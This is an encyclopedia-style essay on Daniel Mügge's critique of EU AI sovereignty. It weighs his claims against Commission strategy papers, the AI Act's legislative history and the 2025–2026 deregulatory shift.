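# Daniel Mügge's critique of EU AI sovereignty

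## The article and the policy it examines

*EU AI sovereignty: for whom, to what end, and to whose benefit?* (2024) is an article by the political economist Daniel Mügge in the *Journal of European Public Policy*. Mügge examines the European Union's ambition to depend less on the United States and China for artificial intelligence (AI), and asks what that independence would be for. He argues that the ambition covers several conflicting aims, and that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has in practice chosen among them. In his reading, the Commission has put the independence of European authorities and firms ahead of citizens' power over technology, has accepted the idea of a global AI race, and has largely neglected people outside the EU. Mügge insists that these were political choices and that the technology did not force them.

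### The author

Mügge is professor of political arithmetic at the University of Amsterdam. His title goes back to William Petty, a seventeenth-century Englishman who surveyed Ireland to help its English rulers govern it, and who coined "political arithmetick" for the use of figures in government. According to the university's announcement of his appointment, *Daniel Mügge Professor of Political Arithmetic* (2016), he would study the political decisions behind the formulas that measure economies. He did so until 2021 with a team called FickleFormulas. One of their papers, by Mügge and Juliette Alenda-Demoutiez, deals with South Africa, where the unemployment rate excludes people who have given up looking for work. That choice of definition is not apparent from the published percentage. On his University of Amsterdam profile, Mügge argues that such choices are unavoidable but become a problem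 when they are mistaken for neutral technique. His article on AI applies the same suspicion to the slogan of AI sovereignty.

Since 2022 he has led RegulAite, a project on how the EU governs AI and deals with other powers in doing so. The Dutch Research Council funds it with a five-year grant of €1.5 million. In its announcement, *NWO Vici grant awarded to ACES affiliate Daniel Mügge* (2022), the university presented the project as helping Europe's attempts to protect its "digital sovereignty", language that Mügge later criticized. He supports investment in European technology but objects to the purposes it serves. In an interview with the university, *Europe's digital dilemma* (2025), he argued that the EU must invest in its own tech industry to regain control over its digital environment.

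### Strategic autonomy, digital sovereignty and AI sovereignty

"Strategic autonomy" began as a defence term. In December 2013 the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet, wrote that a stronger arms industry could enhance Europe's strategic autonomy. *EU strategic autonomy 2013-2023*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, defines the term as the EU's capacity to act without depending on other countries in strategically important areas. Brexit, Donald Trump's first presidency and a more assertive China widened the debate from 2017, the pandemic added supply chains in 2020, and since 2021 the idea has spread to virtually every EU policy. Officials meanwhile began using other phrases instead, such as "open strategic autonomy", "strategic sovereignty" and "resilience".

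Digital sovereignty is the aim of controlling the digital technologies, infrastructure and rules on which a society depends. Madiega (2020), in *Digital sovereignty for Europe*, another paper from the Parliament's research service, describes it as Europe's ability to act independently in the digital world. Madiega starts from the worry that citizens, businesses and member states are all losing control over their data, their capacity to innovate, and their power to make and enforce law. Whereas strategic autonomy concerns only the EU's position towards other powers, digital sovereignty also concerns the control held by these groups, whose interests may differ.

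One of Madiega's examples shows how a state's sovereignty can conflict with that of its citizens. When governments built contact-tracing apps in the spring of 2020, technical choices by Apple and Google hindered some national designs, including France's StopCovid. The episode fuelled calls for digital sovereignty. But the French design sent data to a central server, while the two companies favoured one that kept more of it on people's phones. If the French state had prevailed over Apple, its citizens would arguably have lost some privacy.

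The term "AI sovereignty" applies the broader idea of sovereignty to one technology and is just as ambiguous. The label is Mügge's. In a March 2024 summary of the article for a London School of Economics blog, he writes that one "could" use it for the ambition of having Europe stand on its own feet in AI. "Jurisdictional sovereignty" and "citizen sovereignty", which name two versions of that ambition, are also his analytical terms. In the strategies he examines, the Commission uses the slogan "AI made in Europe", in use since 2018, and describes its goal as "human-centric AI". Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, pledged "technological sovereignty" when she took office in 2019 and spoke of "digital sovereignty" in 2020.

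Later writers have treated "AI sovereignty" as a goal. In *Beware of Geeks Bearing Gifts*, whose subtitle refers to "true" sovereignty in frontier AI, Moës and colleagues (2026) offer policymakers a framework for designing and ranking measures. They count 92 initiatives in four Commission communications to which it could apply. They use the term as a standard that a policy can meet or miss, while Mügge treats it as a question that the policy has left unanswered.

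### Who makes EU law, and what the AI Act does

The Commission proposes EU laws. It also publishes strategies, plans and white papers, which announce intentions but are not legally binding. A proposal becomes law once the European Parliament and the Council of the EU agree on a text. Voters elect the Parliament directly, and the Council consists of ministers from the 27 member states. Both can amend the Commission's draft, and negotiators from all three institutions usually settle the final wording in private. National authorities then handle much of the enforcement.

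Member states have different views. In an interview with the University of Amsterdam (2022), Mügge contrasted Germany, which favours stricter rules because it is cautious about personal data, with Estonia, which sees a chance to become a digital laboratory and gains more from looser rules. A Commission strategy is therefore weaker evidence of what "the EU" wants than it may seem.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, went through this procedure between the Commission's proposal in April 2021 and publication in July 2024. It sets duties according to risk, regardless of whether the maker is European. It bans a few practices, including using AI to manipulate people in harmful ways. Systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school count as high-risk, and their makers must manage the risks, document how the system works and allow for human oversight. Chatbot makers must make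 clear to users that they are talking to a machine. Most other software carries no new duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, with heavier obligations for the most powerful.

### The special issue

Mügge's article appeared in a special issue called "Digital Sovereignty – Rhetoric and Reality". The editors, Falkner, Heidebrecht and colleagues (2024), asked in *Digital sovereignty* whether talk of sovereignty had come with actual changes in policy. The issue's nine articles cover topics including competition rules for large platforms, industrial policy, internet standards, digital finance, copyright and cloud computing. The editors found a move towards more control of the digital in every area, but the language of sovereignty accompanied it only in some. Their explanation is that invoking sovereignty helps a speaker in one venue, policy area or country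 and hurts them in another.

The editors compare words with deeds, and judge the deeds by whether they bring "more control". Mügge instead asks who gets that control and what they intend to do with it, a question that applies even where words and deeds match perfectly. When the editors discuss trade-offs, they mean when it is advantageous to use the word "sovereignty", whereas Mügge means which goals a policy gives up to pursue others.

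### The argument about vagueness

A Europe that is self-reliant in AI could use that capacity for almost any purpose. A chip manufacturer may expect subsidies, a privacy campaigner may expect curbs on Google, and a trade unionist may expect a say in how employers use algorithms. All of them can support the same programme in good faith, which is why Mügge writes that the vagueness of "AI made in Europe" lets it work as a "rallying flag".

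These aims conflict when the programme has to spend money and write rules. A government that wants to grow large European AI companies quickly has a reason to be lenient with them, which conflicts with the aim of checking corporate power. Someone then chooses between the two aims in a budget line or a subclause, with little debate because the programme's supporters thought they had already agreed.

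The first half of this argument is well supported, and others had made it earlier. In *European Digital Sovereignty*, Christakis (2020) judged the concept nearly meaningless in law but extremely powerful in politics, because it is broad enough to cover very different demands. The European Commission's *Towards a Common Understanding of EU Digital Sovereignty* (2026) concedes that conceptions of the term remain "fragmented" and proposes a framework with four layers: governance; infrastructure, software and data; products and markets; and people. This framework is tidier than earlier conceptions and includes citizens, but it does not set an order of priority for when the demands of markets and people conflict, which is the case Mügge cares about.

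The second half of Mügge's claim, that vagueness keeps the choice from being debated, is harder to establish. *Sending Signals or Building Bridges?* (Wenzelburger and König, 2025) compared speeches by top Commission officials and members of the European Parliament. It found that speakers did not mention digital sovereignty very often and did not link it closely to specific policy ideas. The loose link supports Mügge, but the low frequency weakens the case that the phrase has much political influence. His argument is probably stronger for "AI made in Europe", a phrase he finds repeatedly in the Commission's AI plans.

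Vagueness can also be useful. Wenzelburger and König point out that it may let policy actors bring different political groups together. The EU system needs a parliamentary majority and the support of most of the 27 governments, so a sharper goal might have produced no programme at all. Mügge's own account also shows that some debate took place. Parliament proposed amendments to the AI Act on environmental damage and on people who lose out from digitalisation, but little of them survived. Since these issues seem to have been contested openly, the charge of hidden choices fits the Commission's strategies better than the law.

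In June 2026 the Commission presented a package of measures on chips, cloud, AI and open-source software under the banner of technological sovereignty. Its communication on tech sovereignty rules out isolation, protectionism and decoupling, but is less clear about whom sovereignty should benefit. Tech Policy Press's *Does Europe Really Have a Plan for Tech Sovereignty?* (2026) makes a complaint very close to Mügge's title, that Europe has stopped discussing which technology to develop, by whom and for what purposes. Its explanation differs from Mügge's, however. Drawing on the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier, it attributes the problem to hype, which makes AI look like an urgent necessity and such questions seem like a luxury. A clearer definition of sovereignty would help if the problem is a vague word, but would change little if the problem is urgency. Mügge's finding that the Commission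 accepts the idea of a race suggests that both contribute.

### What the documents can show

Mügge's evidence consists of texts. He proposes three dimensions, each a choice between two aims, then maps the Commission's AI strategy since 2018 and the negotiations over the AI Act onto them. He names three strategy papers in his summary: the 2018 Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence, the 2020 White Paper, and *Fostering a European Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, the 2021 update of the Coordinated Plan.

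The Commission would not necessarily accept Mügge's own dimensions. Its stated bet, as Madiega describes it, was that high ethical standards would give European developers a competitive advantage because customers would come to prefer AI they could trust. On that theory, a single policy protects citizens and helps Europe catch up with America, with no trade-off between the two. A reader applying Mügge's scheme to a sentence about "trustworthy AI" has to decide whether it is about protecting citizens or helping exporters. The theory may well be wrong, but showing that requires evidence about markets, and strategy papers contain little of it.

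Close reading is good at showing which goals an institution repeats in public, which it mentions once and drops, and which come with money or a legal duty. Statistical methods cover more text but capture less of this detail. *Opening the Black Box of EU Digital Sovereignty*, by Turobov, Farrand Carrapico and Farrand, applies topic modelling, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, to 808 EU policy documents and 156 academic articles. This method can trace how a theme spreads over the years, but it cannot distinguish a paragraph that endorses the AI race from one that deplores it. A human reader can, but the result depends on that reader's judgement.

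The wording of an AI strategy does not reveal the motives behind it. Officials write strategies to persuade, and they may talk of a race because they believe there is one or because they think it will get finance ministers to spend more. Omissions are also hard to interpret. If a strategy hardly criticises large tech companies, the Commission may not mind them, or it may have been dealing with them elsewhere, notably in the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the biggest platforms.

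Such texts can establish even less about effects. In the abstract of *EU AI sovereignty: for whom, to what end, and to whose benefit?*, Mügge writes that the EU's orientation "resonates with and feeds into" rising geo-economic tensions. The texts can show that the orientation resonates with these tensions, but the claim that it feeds into them is causal and would need evidence of how Washington and Beijing reacted.

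Mügge's claim that the outcome was a political choice is better supported, because successive versions of the AI Act record what was proposed and what was dropped. The Parliament's amendments prove that legislators had put forward an alternative. Establishing who removed it, and in exchange for what, would require the negotiators' own accounts.

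## Three choices hidden in AI sovereignty

Mügge's three choices concern for whom Europe seeks independence, to what end, and to whose benefit. In his view, each question has two answers, and a policy that serves one gives up some of the other. The earliest of the three strategy papers he names is the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (December 2018), a short communication with a long annex of actions and budgets. It followed up an AI strategy that the Commission had published that April. Officials from the member states, Norway and Switzerland helped prepare the plan, so it reflects the wishes of national governments as well as the Commission's. The Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* followed in February 2020. In April 2021 the Commission revised the plan and, on the same day, proposed the AI Act.

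### For whom: European authorities and firms, or citizens

Jurisdictional sovereignty is the independence of the EU, its authorities and its firms from other AI powers, above all the United States and China. Mügge describes it as a "happy marriage" between European authorities and tech companies in Europe. A government with this aim might subsidise domestic suppliers, buy from them and let them help set research priorities. Citizen sovereignty is citizens' power over technology, including against large companies, largely regardless of those companies' nationality. A government pursuing it might restrain dominant firms, make automated decisions easier to contest, or give workers a say before an employer installs a new system.

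Mügge finds that the Commission's strategy is mainly jurisdictional and that criticism of corporate motives hardly figures in it. The Commission's choice of partners supports his reading. In the 2018 annex, it wrote that Europe could establish its "strategic autonomy in AI" only if national and EU money went in the same direction and drew in large private investments. It planned a Leaders' Group of senior figures from industry and research institutes to draw up a common research agenda, and did not mention trade unions or consumer organisations as members. More revealingly, the White Paper described Europe's weakness in online platforms as a "competitive disadvantage in data access". The Commission was objecting to European firms' lack of data rather than to how much the platforms know about Europeans, which would be a privacy campaigner's complaint.

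Other passages contradict Mügge's reading. In the White Paper, the Commission acknowledged that citizens fear being "left powerless" when algorithms make decisions about them. It warned that employers could use AI to watch their staff and that state authorities could use it for mass surveillance. It also called building trust "a policy objective in itself", which is hard to reconcile with the view that rights mattered only as a selling point. In *Fostering a European approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the Commission explained that rejected job applicants can struggle to prove that an algorithm treated them unfairly. It also presented the AI Act as an addition to the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, both proposed laws on online platforms.

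These passages offer citizens protection but not power over the technology. The Commission mostly traced harm to opaque algorithms, biased data and faulty design, and much less to how companies make money. Someone with a right to contest a decision still has no say in whether an employer or benefits office should use the system at all. The White Paper comes closest to offering such a say when it calls the involvement of "social partners", meaning employers' associations and trade unions, a crucial factor for AI at work, but the Commission attached no action to that statement. Mügge's finding holds if citizen sovereignty means power over technology, but it is too harsh if legal protection counts.

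The two aims can also support each other. In *How a hybrid approach to AI sovereignty is shaping EU digital policy*, Simpson cites a study for the European Parliament which found that reliance on foreign digital infrastructure leaves the EU "inherently vulnerable to geopolitically driven coercion". If a foreign government cut off a hospital's cloud service, patients would suffer as well as the state. Public capacity can also help to enforce rights, since a regulator with its own engineers and computers can check a company's claims about how a model behaves. In *The EU's AI Power Play*, Csernatoni (2025) supports both aims. She warns that deregulation could erode democratic oversight, and also calls for more investment and for Europe to have its own digital infrastructure. Youngs (2025) is closer to Mügge. In *Rethinking EU Digital Policies*, Youngs argues that the pursuit of tech sovereignty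 has often sidelined democracy, and proposes a strategy of "tech citizenship" built on citizen engagement and accountability.

European ownership solves only the problems that foreign ownership causes. Tech Policy Press' *Why Made in Europe Won't Fix AI's Deeper Problems* cites a Commission report on AI tools in public administrations, where officials worried about privacy, misleading results, built-in bias, intellectual property and environmental impact. A European supplier might ease the privacy worry by keeping data out of reach of foreign authorities, but a European chatbot can be just as misleading as an American one.

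The aims conflict most directly over money, because a euro spent on a data centre cannot be spent on inspectors. Badly spent money can also serve neither aim. The AI Now Institute warns in *Situating the Current Political Moment* that, without a clear idea of the public interest, European funds may mainly benefit the digital giants that already dominate AI. Moës and colleagues found conflicts between sovereignty aims in the EU's AI Gigafactory Initiative, a plan for very large computing centres, and argue that a narrowly economic view obscures them.

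Market power is more complicated. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Digital Sovereignty Is a Democratic Imperative* notes that the EU fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, but describes enforcement as cautious and often shaped by geopolitical concerns such as Ukraine. If dependence on Washington makes the Commission timid towards American companies, more independence would help citizens. But the difficulty would return once Europe had a dominant technology company of its own to regulate.

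### To what end: winning the race, or leaving it

AI race logic holds only if prosperity depends on AI and the leaders take most of the gains. If AI matters enormously but latecomers can buy or copy it cheaply, coming second does little harm. A government that believes both has good reason to raise investment, attract specialists and speed up the use of AI throughout the economy. Mügge's alternative starts from other problems, such as inequality, duller jobs and environmental damage. A government that put those first could use its independence to slow AI down where it made work worse, or spend the money on something else.

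Mügge concludes that the Commission embraced the race, but his best-known piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. In his summary for the LSE, he quotes the White Paper's statement that "the race for global leadership [in AI] is ongoing", adding the bracketed words himself. The original sentence begins "In all these domains", referring to industries in which the Commission hoped for European champions, including health, transport, forestry and space. The passage is about where AI research centres should specialise, so AI is part of the race. But this race is limited to selected industries, several of which the Commission considered European strengths, and is narrower than a general race with America and China.

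In the White Paper, the European Commission also sounds less alarmed than one would expect if it believed that AI was winner-takes-all. It accepted that Europe was weak in consumer platforms but wrote that "each new wave of data brings opportunities", and it expected the next wave to come largely from industry. In 2018 the Commission had cited McKinsey estimates that put AI investment in 2016 at €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. The White Paper gives the top of the European range, €3.2 billion, and the bottom of the North American one, €12.1 billion, which makes the gap look as small as the estimates allow.

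Other evidence still supports Mügge's conclusion. In the 2018 annex the Commission predicted that AI "will be the main driver of economic and productivity growth", and in the accompanying communication it raised the fear of Europe "being a consumer of solutions developed elsewhere". By the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence 2021 Review* (2021), the goal was to reap "first-mover adopter advantages", which come from using AI early rather than building it. When the Commission wrote in the White Paper that hospitals and public administrations should "rapidly begin to deploy" AI, the quickest way for many of them to do so was probably to buy an American product. A race to adopt AI can therefore undermine European independence as well as slower, more careful use.

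The Commission did set social goals. Preparing for socio-economic change was one of the three pillars of its 2018 strategy, and in the annex it promised about €35 million to link genome collections and build a shared database of cancer images. But in these plans the Commission treated AI either as the solution or as inevitable. It wrote in 2018 that the world of work would change "sooner rather than later", so workers would need new skills and governments might have to adjust social protection. It did not ask whether some of those changes were worth having. In 2021 it expected new jobs to outweigh the losses. These passages support Mügge better than the line about the race does, because they show the Commission taking the pace of AI for granted even when it worried about the consequences.

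Better cancer diagnosis would serve both ends, but the two conflict over speed and money. A hospital that first spends a year studying how an AI system affects its nurses' work will not be a first mover. The plan also aimed for €20 billion of public and private investment in AI every year, some of which could have gone to other social needs.

Mügge's alternative also faces a difficulty. Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, argue that governing a technology differs from controlling the capabilities that make it powerful, and that the gap between the two will decide Europe's place. If they are right, Europe can leave the race only if it already has some of the control over AI capabilities that the race is meant to produce. Mügge partly concedes this, since he proposes to use AI sovereignty as the way out.

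The disagreement is then about how much capability is enough. A decent system under European control would do for scheduling hospital appointments, even if a better one existed in California. But a second-best system may not protect computer networks at all against a hostile state that uses the strongest available AI to break into them. The more of AI's important uses resemble the network case, the less room Europe has to opt out.

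### To whose benefit: Europeans, or people elsewhere too

Some of the burdens of AI fall on people outside the country that uses it. People have to mine the metals in chips and servers, and the electricity that data centres use adds to emissions that affect everyone. AI also depends on people who prepare its data. Soziopolis' *The more AI progresses, the greater the need for human labor* (2024), an interview with the sociologist Antonio Casilli, deals with this "microwork". Many of these workers are independent micro-entrepreneurs who apply for one small order at a time, so laws that protect employees may not cover them.

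In Mügge's account, a Europe that accepted global responsibility would consider AI's environmental footprint abroad and stop drawing AI specialists away from poorer countries. It would also support innovation that benefits poor people elsewhere and restrict the outsourcing of the most degrading tasks. A Europe concerned only with its own citizens could ignore all of this as long as AI stayed cheap at home. Mügge finds little concern for people outside the EU in the Commission's papers.

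The texts support Mügge's point about skilled workers even more strongly than his summary suggests. In 2018 the European Commission warned of a "brain-drain" and noted that 240,000 Europeans were living in Silicon Valley. It also encouraged governments to make full use of the EU Blue Card, a work permit for highly skilled people from outside the EU, to attract talent. The White Paper proposed a leading research centre that would draw "talent from all over the world". The Commission treated the departure of skilled Europeans as a loss, but did not discuss the countries that skilled workers would leave to come to Europe.

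Mügge's reading fits development policy worst. In the 2018 annex, the European Commission promised expertise and "dedicated financial means" to bring AI into development aid, especially in Africa and the southern Mediterranean. Its examples, precision farming that saves water and forecasts that warn people of extreme weather, are close to what Mügge asks for under innovation. The Commission gave no sum for this promise, though the annex includes figures for items as small as €10 million for collecting language data.

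Environmental harm falls somewhere in between. The Commission wrote in the White Paper that AI's environmental impact needed consideration "across the entire supply chain", but its examples were the resources used in training algorithms and storing data. The 2018 annex mentions mining only in connection with Bitcoin. Mügge grants that the Commission recognised the environmental problem, but objects that it showed little willingness to slow down. There is even less evidence against his criticism on data work. The annex has chapters on skills and data, and calls data a cornerstone for AI, but neither chapter mentions the people who label and clean it.

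Mügge returned to these workers in *The AI Matrix* (2026), a short open-access book he wrote with the political scientists Regine Paul and Vali Stan. In a University of Amsterdam interview about the book, he pointed to the "thousands of poorly paid click workers" who clean data sets and keep AI running. Whereas the article starts from EU policy, the book starts from ownership. Mügge, Paul and Stan argue that tech giants use their infrastructure and data to cement their dominance, while rivalry between China and the United States entrenches dependencies worldwide. Manufacturers in rich countries and farmers in poor ones then have to adjust to a technology that others own. Mügge told the university that he was most surprised by how few companies, in how few countries, dominate the field.

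In the announcement of their book, Stan and his co-authors ask where the race to AI and to tech regulation leaves economies "outside the US, China and Europe". Europe may depend on American suppliers, but its rules and purchases also shape the choices of countries with much less power.

Concentrated ownership links who benefits from AI to who gains control of it. The companies that European citizens struggle to hold to account may also set the terms for click workers abroad. An EU rule making AI companies responsible for working conditions at their contractors would help both groups. The conflict returns when European firms trying to catch up have to follow the same rule, because decent pay for data work costs money and checking suppliers takes time.

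In other cases, helping outsiders requires almost no sacrifice from Europeans. The EU's Copernicus satellites already provide earth-observation data under what the Commission calls a "free, full and open" policy, and the 2018 annex proposed using that data to build AI for climate and agriculture. A farmer in Morocco can use the images without reducing a Spanish farmer's access to them. FEPS's *Digital sovereignty and a new multilateralism for the AI era* (2026) puts "sovereign capacity and international responsibility" under one heading, as parts of a single European approach.

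Countries cannot share skilled people in this way, since an engineer who moves to Munich is no longer working in Tunis. But the engineer usually gains from the move, and a stricter visa policy would protect the home country by making the engineer worse off. Framing the choice as one between Europeans and people elsewhere leaves out this conflict between non-Europeans who emigrate and those who stay.

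### Politics or technology

Mügge extends his closing claim, that politics rather than technology set the EU's course, to AI in general. In the interview on *The AI Matrix*, he argues that governments steer AI and can sometimes refuse it. He rejects the idea that AI is a "technological meteor" that people just have to live with.

The strategy papers give Mügge some support. They show that the Commission knew of concerns about supply chains, workplace surveillance and poorer countries, but gave them far less money and detail than it gave investment and adoption. Internal drafts or minutes showing that officials considered and rejected a slower course would be stronger evidence, as would a comparison of governments that faced the same technology with similar means and chose differently.

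There is some evidence against Mügge's claim, because EU policy has changed with the technology. In 2020 the Commission was counting on low-power chips, industrial data and computing close to the user. It noted that 80% of data processing in the cloud took place in centralised facilities, and expected that share to change markedly by 2025. AI developers instead built ever larger data centres, and the EU responded with its gigafactories. Technology clearly influenced what Europe decided to build, but the purpose of keeping up with the leading powers hardly changed, which fits Mügge's claim rather well.

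Competition from other countries is a bigger problem for the argument, because it is neither a property of the technology nor a free choice by Brussels. If most middle-sized economies adopted similar strategies regardless of their governments' politics, pressure from rivals would explain that strategy better than the Commission's preferences do. Europe could still refuse to race, but it would lose some income and security. Mügge's case would be stronger with an estimate of those losses, which strategy papers cannot provide.

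## Rights, regulation and industrial policy

The AI Act is a harder test of Mügge's argument in *EU AI sovereignty for whom, to what end, and to whose benefit?* than a strategy paper, which is easy for the European Commission to publish, because a law makes companies do things they would otherwise avoid. In *What is the point of AI made in Europe*, Mügge (2024) judged that little of what the European Parliament had proposed on broader harms reached the final law, and that what did lacks "concreteness and teeth".

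### What became of Parliament's amendments

One of the amendments Parliament adopted in June 2023 dealt with the energy consumption of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. It would have required developers to apply standards for reducing energy use and waste, and to design their models so that energy consumption could be measured. Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must record a model's known or estimated energy consumption in technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office can request. The Act does not require them to reduce consumption, leaving that to technical standards and voluntary codes of conduct.

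Another amendment would have made almost every organisation using a high-risk system assess in advance how the system might affect fundamental rights, marginalised groups and the environment. Article 27 of the final Act keeps the assessment but drops the environment from it. The requirement now applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

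The amendment closest to citizen sovereignty was Parliament's proposal that employers consult workers' representatives, with a view to reaching an agreement, before using a high-risk system on their staff. Article 26 only requires employers to inform them beforehand, and a day's notice is enough.

Mügge is right that these three amendments lack force, but slightly too harsh about their substance. Each left something in the Act, and an energy figure that a regulator can demand is concrete. National law also fills part of the gap in workplace protection. The Act lets member states protect workers better than it does, and German works councils already have a say over technology that can monitor staff.

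### Protection without a say

In a March 2025 interview with the University of Amsterdam, Mügge credited the Act with tackling manipulation and discrimination, but argued that it mostly protects individual rights and falls short on AI's wider effects, such as misinformation and its consequences for democracy. He also mentioned other people's worries about education and about young people's attention spans and mental health. In his view the new rules "do not empower society" to steer digital change towards the common good.

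A law based on individual rights works best when a particular person has a grievance, such as a woman whom a hiring system rejects because of her sex. If pupils across a country gradually write worse because chatbots do their essays, the harm may be larger, but no single pupil has much of a case against anyone.

The Act does cover some collective harm. Its heavier duties for the most powerful general-purpose models depend on a definition of "systemic risk" that includes damage to society as a whole. The Digital Services Act also makes the largest platforms assess their effects on elections and public debate. Under both laws, however, the company assesses the risk and a regulator checks its work. Neither law gives schools, unions or voters a way to choose less of the technology, which seems to be what Mügge means by steering. National parliaments can make that choice, and several have restricted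 phones in schools, so the gap he describes is in EU digital law more than in European politics as a whole.

### The pivot of 2025

By the time of that interview, the Commission was already loosening its approach. In *The EU AI Policy Pivot* (2025), Mügge and Leevi Saari, a doctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam and fellow at the AI Now Institute, asked whether this was a capitulation to Donald Trump or a deliberate adaptation. Their main example is the AI Liability Directive, a planned law to help establish who is to blame and who pays when an AI system harms someone. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would not pursue the directive. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for tech sovereignty, also said that the codes of practice under the AI Act would mostly "help and support" AI companies.

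Mügge and Saari describe three forces that shape EU policy. Supporters of competitiveness believe Europe succeeds when its companies beat others on price or quality, so they want deregulation and deeper markets. Advocates of digital sovereignty want governments to build up European suppliers, for instance with "buy European" clauses in public contracts. Institutional inertia weakens both camps, because the member states deliberately designed the EU without a strong executive.

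The essay attributes the directive's failure largely to inertia. The Commission could not gather enough support to advance it, which Mügge and Saari call a sign of "dissensus, not consensus". That complicates Mügge's 2024 claim that EU policy came from political choices, because although the directive failed for political reasons, it is hard to say who chose that result or what they wanted instead.

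None of the three forces stands for citizen sovereignty. The essay does describe supporters of strict rules, but as disillusioned people who have learned how hard such rules are to enforce. If this description is accurate, the alternative Mügge set out in 2024 had few effective backers in Brussels a year later.

Mügge and Saari also suggest that looser rules could be used to draw European firms into an industrial policy. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, European industrial companies pledged to invest €150 billion in AI, while technology executives and heads of state discussed a "drastically simplified" regulatory framework. This comes close to the alliance of authorities and companies that Mügge had found in the strategy papers. Mügge and Saari doubted that such an alliance would produce much without constant pressure from the top, and thought that the threat from Russia might divert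 money and attention from it.

### Delayed duties and new powers

The competitiveness camp got the first result in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission wanted to postpone them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It argued that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready.

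Parliament approved the negotiated text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the law firm Morais Leitão (2026). The Council still had to adopt it formally. The text postpones key duties for high-risk AI systems, but most transparency obligations still apply from August 2026. It also strengthens the ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material, and gives the AI Office more powers.

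In *Ireland's digital moment*, an op-ed in the EU politics magazine The Parliament, one of the members who led the European Parliament's work on the file objected that there had been no impact assessment and warned that such packages sometimes make the law "just weaker".

The omnibus went from proposal to Parliament's final vote in seven months, whereas the AI Act had taken almost three years. This difference matters for the argument about inertia, although postponing a duty is simpler than writing one and the August deadline put pressure on everyone. Even so, the EU institutions that could not produce a liability law acted quickly to give companies more time.

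While the EU eased the pressure on companies that build or use AI for hiring and lending, many of them European, it gained authority over the developers of the largest models, most of them American. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information from developers, evaluate their models, restrict a model's availability in the EU, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

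Mügge had said in his interview with the University of Amsterdam that it is easier to impose tough rules on foreign companies, which is one reason to expect such a pattern. The jurisdictional reading therefore fits 2026 better than the view that Europe is giving up on regulation. But the pattern may be partly due to chance, since legislators had set the August date in 2024, and the rules for general-purpose models also apply to European developers.

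The two camps also began to use the same legislation. The Digital Omnibus started as relief for business, but MLex's *EU lawmakers aim to lever tech sovereignty into digital simplification package* describes amendments intended to reduce reliance on AI and data-processing providers from outside the EU.

### From innovation to welfare

The case for looser rules usually rests on innovation. In its *Competitiveness Compass*, an economic strategy from January 2025, the Commission called "a lack of innovation" the root cause of Europe's weak productivity. In *AI & Innovation*, Mügge (2025) broke this reasoning into three steps, each of which he thinks can fail: innovation raises productivity, productivity brings growth and competitiveness, and these improve people's welfare.

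Innovation raises productivity only if it helps the wider economy make more with less. Mügge argues that a better ChatGPT might transform insurance companies but do much less for many others, while robotics could change manufacturing far more. Many of the most useful systems do not need data centres that cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Other innovations are profitable without making the wider economy more productive, such as algorithms that squeeze small sellers on Amazon's marketplace. He concludes that much of the investment gap between Europe and its rivals is money spent on technologies with limited economy-wide effects.

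Higher productivity does not lead to growth when people need to buy less. Mügge's example is a city that builds bicycle paths everywhere, as Amsterdam has. Residents get around more easily, but measured output shrinks because they buy fewer cars.

Growth can reflect things that nobody should want. Spending on diabetes drugs exceeded $80 billion in 2023, and a healthier society that did not need them would look poorer in the statistics. Meta earned a little over $61 billion in the United States and Canada that year, mostly from advertising. If AI makes its advertisements better at selling clothes that people soon throw away, GDP still rises. Germans work about 25% fewer hours than Americans, which lowers output but leaves more time for family and leisure.

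Mügge argues that rising tariffs have made price competitiveness less important. If European cars cost a little more because their makers pay workers fairly, that may be fine.

Mügge, who has spent years studying how governments calculate figures such as GDP, is most convincing on growth. His argument shows that GDP is a poor measure of welfare, but it doesn't show that Europe can do without growth. Governments pay for hospitals out of taxes on measured income, and would pay for the technology Mügge wants in the same way. His bicycle example is also incomplete, because people who save money on cars will probably spend much of it on something else.

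Mügge's view of generative AI was the riskiest part of his essay. In March 2025 he was thinking mainly of systems that process data and write routine text. By June 2026 the Commission was planning for AI agents that carry out tasks autonomously in businesses. If the same large models can do much of a company's office work, the money Mügge considered a distraction may matter a great deal for productivity. The gains might still be unfair and the jobs unpleasant, but the EU would lose more by choosing not to compete.

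Mügge would concentrate public support on uses of AI that benefit society: energy efficiency in factories, scientific discovery, forecasts of extreme weather, and saving resources. He would use conventional tools, including research funding, incentives for companies, procurement that favours European technology, and digital infrastructure. He denies that this means picking winners. Somebody would still have to decide which uses are "genuinely beneficial", and he does not say who in the essay. In a lecture in Copenhagen, announced in CEMES's *EU AI-policy*, he asked whether the debate about sovereignty and the American alliance was missing "a public debate about which AI future we want". Such a debate could determine which uses are beneficial, but only if its conclusions affected budgets.

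### European alternatives to American technology

Mügge agrees with the Commission that Europe should reduce excessive dependence. In *AI & Innovation* he calls reliance on American technology an invitation to extortion by the White House and endorses the search for alternatives associated with EuroStack, a proposal to build European options at each layer of digital technology. He sets priorities among technologies by asking what would happen if they disappeared. Losing Candy Crush would do no real harm, but if Microsoft withheld security updates for Teams, its workplace communication software, thousands of companies and millions of citizens would be dangerously exposed.

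This is compatible with his 2024 critique, because Europe could build a secure messaging system without joining a race. His position on the race has hardly changed.

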